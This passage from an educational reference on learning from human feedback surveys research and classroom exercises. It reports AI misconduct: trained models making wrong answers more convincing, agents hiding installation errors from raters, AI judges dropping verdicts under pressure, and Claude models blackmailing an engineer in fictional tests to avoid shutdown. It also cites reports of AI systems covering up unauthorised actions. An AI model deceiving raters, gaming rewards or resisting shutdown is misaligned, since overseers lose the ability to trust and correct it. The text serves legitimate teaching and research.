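Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions didn't become harder. In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

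The judges put similar effort into checking the model's work before and after it was trained. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

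The judges' comments suggest that training made the reading model's arguments consistent and its made-up evidence plausible. Before training, the evidence it made up was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, one argument for a wrong answer about academic publishing included convincing statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

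The researchers also trained models on true correctness, rewarding right answers and programs that passed every official test. These models became more correct, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose much less than before. On the reading task, judges often said they were unsure, because nothing had rewarded the model for arguing well. On the programs, judges' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the models were able to improve, so the flawed reward made the earlier models' work more convincing without making it more correct.

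It is unclear how far these results apply to current systems. The models had 7 billion parameters and are years out of date. A more capable model might earn approval by getting the answer right more often, or it might write even better arguments for wrong answers. The judges also had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, so the study measured how people judge answers in a hurry.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than it looks in the table, because the reward didn't include human ratings. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so we should expect its programs to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues defend using the tests in place of ratings by showing that the test results agreed with people's judgments about as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The reading results don't depend on this substitution, and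 they support the same conclusion.

### When raters see only part of the work

Wen's judges had all the information they needed but too little time to use it. In other cases, raters lack the information, and more time wouldn't help. If the tutor says it has checked a student's sources, a rater who sees only the comment can't tell whether it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training does when raters see only part of what happened and have to guess the rest.

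In one example, an AI agent installs software on someone's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The agent first installs some drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install a second package, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide any error message from this installation, but a hidden failure loses 1 extra point because the user would rather know.

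If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent never tried the second package, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. The first is worth 1 and the second −5, so the rater values this log at −2:

| What happened | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | 11 |
| The second failed, with an error in the log | −4 | −4 |
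| The second failed, with the error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Hiding errors makes an agent perform worse but look better. If the second installation works half the time, an agent that tries it openly earns an average of 3.5 points and appears to earn 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so training favours it, even though the rater is honest and judges the log correctly.

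A more suspicious rater would solve the problem in this case. If the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure more than five times in six, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But suspicion can backfire. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point but looks like −4.4 to the rater. Trying the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5, so training favours a pointless attempt because it shows the rater that no failure is hidden.

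Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They compare the second to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their theorem assumes that what raters see depends only on what happened. They prove that if training on the raters' choices then selects a policy that isn't the best, that policy shows at least one of the two failures compared with the best one. The theorem excludes cases where the best policy looks as good to the raters as the selected one. Deception here means causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

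The result assumes that the rater's guesses stay the same as the agent's behavior changes. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would not be fooled on average. Real raters may learn to spot a trick after seeing it a few times, but a rater who never discovers the hidden errors has no reason to become suspicious.

If developers knew what raters believed about the parts they couldn't see, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Doing so produced the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary training failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how the user values each case separately.

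### Helping raters judge

The usual reply is that developers should help raters judge better instead of giving up on their judgment. The white lines in the robot's video were an easy way to do this. When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness, as in Wen's comparison. For other work, they can give raters more time, more information or an assistant.

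More time helps with some tasks. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can settle those questions. But at ten minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take almost 17,000 hours.

Extra time also does little to help people who can't check what they read. The first reading reward was based on judgments from an experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which people had no time limit but evaluated arguments about a passage they weren't allowed to read in full. The model trained on that reward raised judging errors more than either of the others did.

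Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters full information some of the time, and combining these few expensive judgments with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what it did, though this works only if raters can get honest answers, which is an unsolved problem.

AI models can also help the rater. A model can point out possible errors, generate tests for a program, or break a task into parts that are easier to check. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the rater decides between them, so a model can win by exposing the other's mistakes. Early evidence on debate was mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led people to more truthful answers.

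Modest help for raters could make a big difference because training amplifies their preferences. Suppose a critique raises the share of raters who spot the tutor's polished misreadings from 10% to 40%. Most raters would still miss them, but raters overall would choose these comments over sound ones 42% of the time instead of 63%. After training at β = 4, polished misreadings would make up less than 2% of comments instead of 34%.

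The same amplification applies to any error that the critique never catches. If one comment in a thousand contains such an error, and raters choose those comments over sound ones 70% of the time, they make up about 3.5% of comments after training. A critique that works on today's mistakes may therefore work less well on those that remain once developers have trained against it.

For this reason, developers should test assistance on errors that have already got past raters. Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that most research on AI assistance hadn't done this. Their own test of a different tool, a probe of the model's internal activity, shows why it matters. Earlier researchers had found that a similar probe worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. When Wen and colleagues used their probe to look for incorrect programs from their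 own trained model, it did little better than guessing.

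## Written principles and AI judges in place of human ratings

Developers can replace human raters in most comparisons by writing down the principles that good answers should follow and having an AI model judge answers against them. The rule for the writing tutor kept failing because a program can't tell which weakness in an essay is the most serious. A language model often can, so the principles can be short and general.

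### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known version of this method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected to human ratings of harm for two reasons. Nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what the labels are training a model to do. Anthropic's crowd workers had also rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so an earlier model often refused to discuss anything controversial. The researchers kept human ratings of helpfulness and replaced the ratings of harm with short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages.

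In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harm. When someone wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then draw a principle at random and have the model criticise its answer against that principle and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the new answer explains that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers do this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, most of them written by a model. They then fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

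The second stage is RLHF with an AI model in place of the rater. The tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A second model judges which answer better fits a principle, such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is a probability, such as 70% for the first answer. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as before.

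Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these workers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, while the raters who produced the older model's training data were not.

The principles may have mattered less than the name "Constitutional AI" suggests. Using more of them didn't make the rewritten answers less harmful. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when they rewrote answers without criticizing them first. Much of the improvement probably came from what the model had already learned about harm.

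Too much training still caused over-optimisation. Some models became harsh, or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The judge's confidence could make this worse. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were close to 0 or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, so at β = 4 training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 96 million. A label of 60% implies a gap of 0.41 and multiplies the odds by only about 5.

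### How companies use their documents now

Anthropic's current constitution is 23,000 words long and rules out even white lies, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses it in training. Claude first trains on AI-written documents about the constitution, in the style of ordinary internet text. It then trains on example answers that follow the constitution, some of which Claude produces by drafting a reply and rewriting it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Finally, it trains by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The constitution now affects the documents and example answers Claude trains on, as well as what earns reward.

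OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks its rules by level of authority. OpenAI was already rewarding models for following it at the time of the GPT-4o failure in 2025. *How we measure alignment* now lists breaches of Model Spec principles among the failures OpenAI tests for in its GPT-6.2 models. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In one study, models that often tried to work out what an evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

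A written document is easier to revise and criticize than a set of ratings. A developer who finds the tutor too flattering can change a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons, and outsiders can read the sentence and object to it.

### When principles conflict

Two sensible principles in the same document can call for different answers to the same request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request set responsible creativity against moral instruction by asking for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. The researchers also added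 versions in which the user favoured one of the values.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An AI model scored each answer on each value, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the about 300,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

The researchers suspected that models disagree most where a specification is unclear. To test this, they took the answers of five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec, and gave them to three AI judges along with the whole document. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 requests:

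| | Random requests | All 12 models disagree strongly | OpenAI's models disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle row is unsurprising, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last row is better evidence of a fault in the document. When the researchers read such cases, they found some where every option broke a principle. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, helping may be unsafe, but refusing goes against "assume best intentions".

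But such contradictions seem uncommon. Even in the last column, at least one of the five answers passed about 95% of the time, even though the researchers had built the requests to cause conflict. The Model Spec more often failed to separate good answers from poor ones. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every model refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but all the answers passed.

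The judges also disagreed about what the principles meant. One failed 48% of the answers and the other two about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on 72% of answers on average, compared with the 52% expected if they had failed answers at random at the same rates. OpenAI's human raters for InstructGPT agreed about as often as the AI judges did. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but replacing people with AI judges doesn't end disagreement.

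Most of the judges' disagreements came from different readings of a principle, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate.

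The researchers' own readings are open to question too. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because the Model Spec lets a model present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Someone else could reply that whether vaccines cause more harm than good is a question of fact, not opinion.

A judge may also apply a rule less strictly when checking many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed judges an answer to a parent who had asked about melatonin for a 10-year-old. The answer called melatonin generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the answer against only the Model Spec's rule on regulated advice, but found none when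 it checked the answer against the whole Model Spec.

Almost all the inconsistencies that Liao and colleagues found were in this direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Training the judge and clarifying the rules made its judgments more consistent, although a consistent judge can still be wrong. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. The judges in the stress test also read the whole Model Spec at once, so they may have missed violations that a rule-by-rule check would have caught.

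### Honest or encouraging

Suppose the tutor's specification has two principles, to be honest and to be encouraging. The student who nearly gave up after the last harsh comment hands in the essay that loses its argument halfway, and asks whether it is any good. The tutor could reply in several ways:

| Comment | Honest? | Encouraging? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's excellent. I wouldn't change a thing." | No | Yes |
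| "No. The argument falls apart halfway." | Yes | No |
| "The opening is vivid. Halfway through, you drop your main point. Shall we find where?" | Yes | Probably |
| "The opening is vivid, and I can see how hard you worked." | Nothing in it is false | Yes |

A ban on white lies, like the one in Anthropic's constitution, rules out the first comment. The question about the dropped point satisfies both principles, and a good teacher would usually write something like it. But praising only the opening may do more to keep this student writing. Whether that praise is honest depends on whether leaving out the lost argument misleads the student. The judges of the science curriculum disagreed over the same issue.

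Suppose the developer follows Bai and colleagues and draws one principle at random for each comparison. A judge applying the honesty principle picks the question over the praise 90% of the time, and a judge applying the encouragement principle picks it 20% of the time. If both principles are equally likely to be drawn, the question wins 55% of comparisons. If the developer adds a second encouragement principle that rewords the first, the question wins only 43%. If the tutor starts out equally likely to give either reply and β = 4, it would ask the question 69% of the time after training with the first list and 25% with the second. Many of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles were similar to one another, so how much each idea counted depended partly on how many principles expressed it.

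The developer could instead rank honesty above encouragement. The judge would then use encouragement only to choose between honest comments, so it would pick the praise if the praise counts as honest and the question if it doesn't. Adding a rule that the tutor must mention any serious problem the student could still fix would settle this case, but it would leave open what the tutor should say if the essay is due in five minutes. Like an incomplete contract, the specification has gaps that someone must use judgment to fill.

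### AI judges under pressure

AI judges are usually trained in much the same way as the models they judge, so they may also tend to defer to people. Wu, who secretly swapped human raters' choices, also tested 15 AI models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked why. Nine of the models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

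In another version, Wu correctly named the answer that the model had chosen, but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Wu gave no argument for this. The median model gave up its choice 91% of the time. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false statement for the other two.)

The models could reread their first reply, so they may have objected to the false statement without having firm preferences. When Wu had them give only a label in that reply, four of the 15 models became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 52%, although it could still read its label. Six models caught nearly all the false statements with or without an explanation in their first reply.

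The 91% doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong, because developers don't normally dispute the judge's verdict after each comparison. On a close pair, it may be reasonable for an assistant to defer to the person it is helping. But a judge that changes its verdict without being given a reason is unreliable whenever it is shown someone's opinion, for example when the developer's instructions hint at the expected verdict. Most of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may give in less often.

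### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

If a judge prefers the comment that asks about the dropped point, training makes that comment more likely, but the tutor could learn to be honest, to ask questions or to write longer comments. Explaining the preference could narrow down what it learns. For example, a tutor that has learned that students can't fix problems they don't know about should also mention a missing source.

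Kutasov and colleagues tested whether explanations help, using a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the researchers concluded that it didn't carry over to a model acting on its own with email and other tools.

They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

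| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in every example of resisting temptation, but good behaviour alone taught the model little. To get replies with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions when they generated the replies and removed them before training. The advice examples worked about as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the person faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour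 rate was 19%.

The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations that model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In a related test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

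"Reasoning" here means the explanation in a reply. The experiments don't prove that the model acts for the reasons it gives, and Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed that people often don't either. Replies with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways. But the tests measured what the models did, so training on explanations changed their behavior as well as how they talked.

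*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of AI models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

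These two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training had narrow effects, and their successes came from a few kinds of test on older models. They showed that teaching a model reasons can have effects that carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers still can't count on this. Checking a model's reasons is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a developer who reads the reasoning it does write may miss what decided the answer.

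### Standards instead of preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that human preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the view that an AI should satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible, or the combined preferences of its users if it serves many people. A ranking of options leaves out the values behind it, and some values can't be compared on a single scale. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected.

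For the tutor, the relevant standards would be those of good teaching. By those standards, a rater who picks praise because it is pleasant to read has made a mistake, whereas RLHF treats that choice as part of the goal. Standards can also stay the same when people's wishes change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system can satisfy them by changing what they want. A tutor that praised every essay might lead students to want only praise, and then satisfy them by giving it.

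One objection is that somebody still has to choose the standards. Bai and colleagues say that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay hidden. They admit that they chose their own ad hoc, and they wanted more people involved in future. But teachers, parents and students disagree about what good teaching is, and any fair way to settle that disagreement involves asking them. This brings back the problems of non-attitudes, constructed preferences and choosing a voting rule. A defender of preferences could add that an agreed standard is just what people prefer after thinking it over.

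Somebody also has to judge how the standards apply. "Good teachers don't mislead their students" doesn't settle whether the tutor may praise the opening and leave out the lost argument. But written standards let people see and challenge more of the judgments that go into training, which is very hard to do with 160,000 separate clicks.

### Where a program can check the answer

For some tasks, developers don't need human raters or an AI judge. If software can check a sum against the known answer or run code against thorough tests, an answer that only looks right earns no reward. Rewards of this kind made the programs in Wen and colleagues' study more correct.

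The check has to match what the teacher wants. Code can pass its tests and be impossible to maintain, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the task. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that teaching Claude its constitution would prevent this when training tasks encourage it, and they say developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. They also warn that companies are rapidly expanding training on outcomes, so safety training based on ordinary chats may carry over less well than it used to.

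Little of the tutor's work can be checked this way. A program could catch invented quotations by confirming that every quotation in a comment appears in the essay, but it would miss the polished misreadings, which quote the student accurately. The developer could instead reward the tutor when a student's next essay gets a higher mark. That is closer to what the teacher wants, but the mark takes weeks to arrive and depends on much besides the comment, and a person or an AI model still has to decide it.

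## Classroom exercises that show the difficulty

Most classroom exercises on human feedback cover one step of the process. Students write down what counts as good behaviour, judge answers, or play the model that learns from the judgments. A teacher who wants to show why the whole process is hard will probably need to combine several exercises.

### Writing the reward and playing the model

MIT's STEP Lab publishes a free Everyday AI unit called *4.2 Fine Tuning*. Students do its three activities without using a language model. In the first (45 minutes), they write examples of exchanges they would like with a chatbot, then walk round the room reading one another's. In the second (60 minutes), they write a "reward policy", a set of rules for how the model should behave, and use it in a scoring game. The third takes about an hour, including 20 minutes for a guessing game in which one student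 plays the reward model and the other plays the language model. Teachers need 15 to 20 minutes to prepare each activity.

The unit teaches that a model learns from a score, and that the score comes from somebody's idea of a good answer. Its stated aims are mostly about how the people who write the examples and rate the answers pass on their own biases and tastes. None of the aims covers an answer that follows the policy but defeats its purpose. A teacher could add this by asking whoever plays the language model for the worst answer that would still get full marks. The student who plays the reward model also has a written policy to follow, which a real reward model doesn't.

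Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues ran a game at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in which one side played a robot that had to clean dishes and the other played its developers. The robot's side proposed a way to earn the reward without doing the job properly, the developers changed the reward function to prevent it, and the robot's side tried again. The write-up doesn't include how long a game took.

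The six groups that played came up with few distinct ideas. Most of their proposals hid the dirt by stacking the dishes, turning them over or painting over the stains. The simulated hand that blocked the camera used the same trick. When the robot was rewarded for each dish it cleaned, it could also dirty clean dishes and wash them again.

The game shows how quickly a patched rule fails again. The narrow range of ideas is also instructive, because a developer who tries to foresee every trick will probably think of the same few. But the game has no human raters, and the students who play the robot cheat on purpose, unlike a training algorithm. Students who can program could then use the public code from *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated cleaning task.

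The same teaching team gave students a sweet each time they answered a question in class, without announcing the rule. More students began to answer, though not all did. The team used this to illustrate reinforcement learning, but it also illustrates a proxy, since students got a sweet for any answer, regardless of its quality.

In other games, students don't choose the reward. In the UT Environmental Science Institute's *Humans vs. AI Game Activity*, a moderator behind a screen moves a counter and adds or removes points according to a hidden key, and the players work out which actions earn points. The institute's lesson plan, *Humans VS. Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets aside 90 minutes. Students learn how an agent can discover a good policy from points alone, but they don't ask whether the points reward the right thing.

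### Judging the answers

In rating exercises, students do the work of the people who supply the data. Zhao (2026), in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, describes a 15-minute activity for groups of three or four in a class at Brandeis University. Each group spends five minutes writing three to five criteria for a good answer. Each student then spends three minutes scoring two answers alone and picking a winner, and the group spends seven minutes comparing results.

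Both answers explain opportunity cost to a high-school student in three sentences. One is formal and about twice as long as the other, which uses the example of spending $15 on lunch. Zhao asks students whether the length attracted them, and whether they disagreed about the criteria or about how to apply them. The activity shows that people can share written criteria and still choose differently. It doesn't show whether anyone would make the same choice again, or how training on the choices would affect a model. For a longer session, Zhao's worksheet *LLM Preference Annotation (RLHF)* has five more pairs. In one pair, one answer guesses who won a race at the 2028 Olympics and the other admits not knowing.

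The class also includes two short programs. The first generates 1,000 pairs of answers in which raters choose the longer one 80% of the time, then trains a simple classifier to predict their choices from length. The classifier should be right about 80% of the time. If length alone predicts the choices in a real dataset this well, the reward model will learn to favour longer answers. Zhao's next question is the best part of the exercise because the program can't answer it: should the developer change the criteria, correct for length, reweight the data or accept length as a real preference?

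The second program gives the first-listed answer a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations and counts how often that answer wins. Zhao's slide gives a win rate of about 62%, but the program should produce about 58%. Both answers vary in quality, so the gap between them has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a single answer, and the bonus is only 0.21 of the gap's standard deviation. A class could find this mistake by running the program with more pairs.

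Both programs have the bias they detect built in, so they teach students how to look for a bias but not how common it is. Running the first program on real comparisons, such as those in HH-RLHF, would fix that.

In a Stanford assignment described in *Preference Tuning & Alignment*, Yang has students label their own preferences and then adapt a language model to them. Yang urges students to take the labelling seriously because the default course project will use everyone's data. Students who label carelessly will therefore see the effects in their own model, and their classmates may see them too. But each student provides the labels, trains the model and uses it, so nobody has to guess what anyone else wants. Labelling some of the pairs again a week later would show students how many of their earlier labels they still agree with.

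A homework task at National Taiwan University has students train a model either to agree or to disagree with generating art in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. It shows that the same method pushes a model towards whichever view the data favours. The task leaves out the hard part, deciding which view to train for, because the students know from the start which one they want.

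### A reward model in a few lines of code

Zhao's length program is a very small reward model. The program below, written for this reference, extends it and should take about 45 minutes with a class that knows some Python. It simulates comments by the writing tutor that vary in usefulness and praise. Comments with more praise tend to be less useful, because a short comment has limited room. Simulated raters compare pairs of comments, and the program learns how much weight they give to each quality. It then picks the comment with the highest learned score out of 64, and repeats this 1,000 times.

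```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def comments(size):
    useful = rng.normal(size=size)
    praise = -0.6 * useful + 0.8 * rng.normal(size=size)
    return useful, praise

bias, n = 2, 20000
u1, p1 = comments(n)
u2, p2 = comments(n)
du, dp = u1 - u2, p1 - p2
chose_first = rng.random(n) < 1 / (1 + np.exp(-(du + bias * dp)))

w_useful, w_praise = 0, 0
for step in range(2000):
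    predicted = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-(w_useful * du + w_praise * dp)))
    error = chose_first - predicted
    w_useful += 0.5 * np.mean(error * du)
    w_praise += 0.5 * np.mean(error * dp)

u, p = comments((1000, 64))
score = w_useful * u + w_praise * p
best = score == score.max(axis=1, keepdims=True)
print(w_useful, w_praise)
print((u * best).sum() / 1000, (p * best).sum() / 1000)
```

The loop fits the Bradley–Terry model by adjusting the two weights a little at a time. Students should change `bias`, the weight that raters give to praise when usefulness has a weight of 1. An average comment scores 0 on both qualities, and the results should be close to these:

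| Raters' weight on praise | Usefulness of the chosen comments | Praise in the chosen comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the best of 64 comments is on average less useful than one picked at random. This happens even though the reward model correctly learns weights of about 1 and 2, the ones the raters used. If students then raise `n` to 200,000, the learned weights become more precise, but the chosen comments stay just as bad.

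The program makes two things too easy. It gives the reward model both qualities as clean numbers, but a real reward model has to learn them from text. It also prints the true usefulness of the result, which no developer can look up in real training.

### A one-hour exercise on paper

The following exercise is this reference's own design, and nobody has yet tested it with a class. It needs only printed sheets. Students read a one-page essay arguing that school should start later. It opens with a vivid scene in a sleepy classroom, but halfway through it turns into a complaint about homework and never returns to its argument. The tutor has written four comments. Three of them come back later in different words, under new letters and in a new order:

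| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What an opening! I could picture that sleepy classroom. You have a gift, so keep writing." | "I loved the start, and the classroom felt real. You're talented. Write more!" |
| B | "The sleepy classroom draws the reader in. Halfway through, you switch to homework. How does that support a later start?" | "Your first scene works well. The second half is about homework. Can you link it back to starting later?" |
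| C | "The second half is off topic. Cut it and write it again." | – |
| D | "Your case against homework is convincing. Add a statistic and an expert's view, then sharpen the conclusion." | "You argue well that there is too much homework. Some data and an expert's opinion would strengthen the ending." |

Comment D is polished but mistakes the digression for the argument. The teacher shouldn't point this out or say what the comments are for.

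| Minutes | What students do |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the essay |
| 5–10 | Rank the four comments privately, from best to worst |
| 10–30 | Write a rule for good comments and attack a partner's rule |
| 30–35 | Rank the three reworded comments without looking back |
| 35–45 | Pool the rankings |
| 45–60 | Discuss the results |

Each student writes a rule of up to three requirements that any good comment must meet, then swaps with a partner. The partner writes a comment that meets every requirement but is still useless or harmful. The rule's author then revises it once, and the partner tries again. Suppose the rule is to name a strength, name the biggest problem and ask a question. The partner might write, "Nice title. Your biggest problem is that you can't write. Do you agree?" If the rule's author adds that the comment must be polite and refer to the text, the partner might reply, "I liked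 the word 'sleepy'. The second half is the biggest problem. Shall we ignore it?"

To pool the rankings, the class uses the Borda count, giving each comment one point for every comment ranked below it. Here is an invented result sheet for ten students:

| Comment | First places | Points |
|---|---|---|
| B (balanced) | 4 | 22 |
| A (praise) | 6 | 18 |
| D (misreading) | 0 | 13 |
| C (blunt) | 0 | 7 |

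| Preference | First ranking | Second ranking | Students who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| A over D | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| B over D | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 |

Students kept the same order in 24 of 30 comparisons. The last row has the most switches, but they nearly cancel out. Both switches in the first row favour praise, perhaps because of the new wording, though two switches would go in the same direction half the time by chance. In a real class, some students may also change their minds because writing a rule made them think harder about what a comment is for.

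Questions for discussion:

- Most students put A first, so why does B win? Cross out C and count again. (In the sample, A and B tie at 12 points.)
- If you switched, was it the wording, a change of mind, or not caring much? How could a developer tell which?
- Who noticed that D misreads the essay? Would twice as many raters have helped?
- If a developer trained the tutor hard on these scores, what would the next student read? What if that student had nearly given up writing?
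- What would you need to find out, and from whom, to know which comment was best?

The exercise covers inconsistent judgments, disagreement, incomplete rules and missed errors in one lesson. It does not cover training, so a class with more time should run the program afterwards. The partner who attacks a rule is also a poor model of an optimiser, because the partner knows what the rule's author intended and deliberately works against that intention.

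### Common misunderstandings

A model doesn't have to want approval to flatter or cheat, though that last point can leave students thinking it does. The training formula has no term for wanting, and flattery becomes more common because it scores well. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reward hacking often means that an agent is optimising its objective exactly as written. Whether some models also develop goals of their own is a separate question, and these exercises don't depend on the answer.

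Human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip and made InstructGPT much more useful than GPT-3, but students who have seen a long series of failures may also conclude that it never works. A more accurate view, given in the overview of MIT's *Outer Alignment*, a reading session on these topics, is that better proxies help without fully solving the problem. The questions a teacher asks can make a difference here. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of an online course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, found that asking how to improve a proposal led to more productive discussions than asking only why it might fail.

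Another common belief is that more raters will cure a bias. They will if each rater errs in a different direction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case where they all err the same way:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

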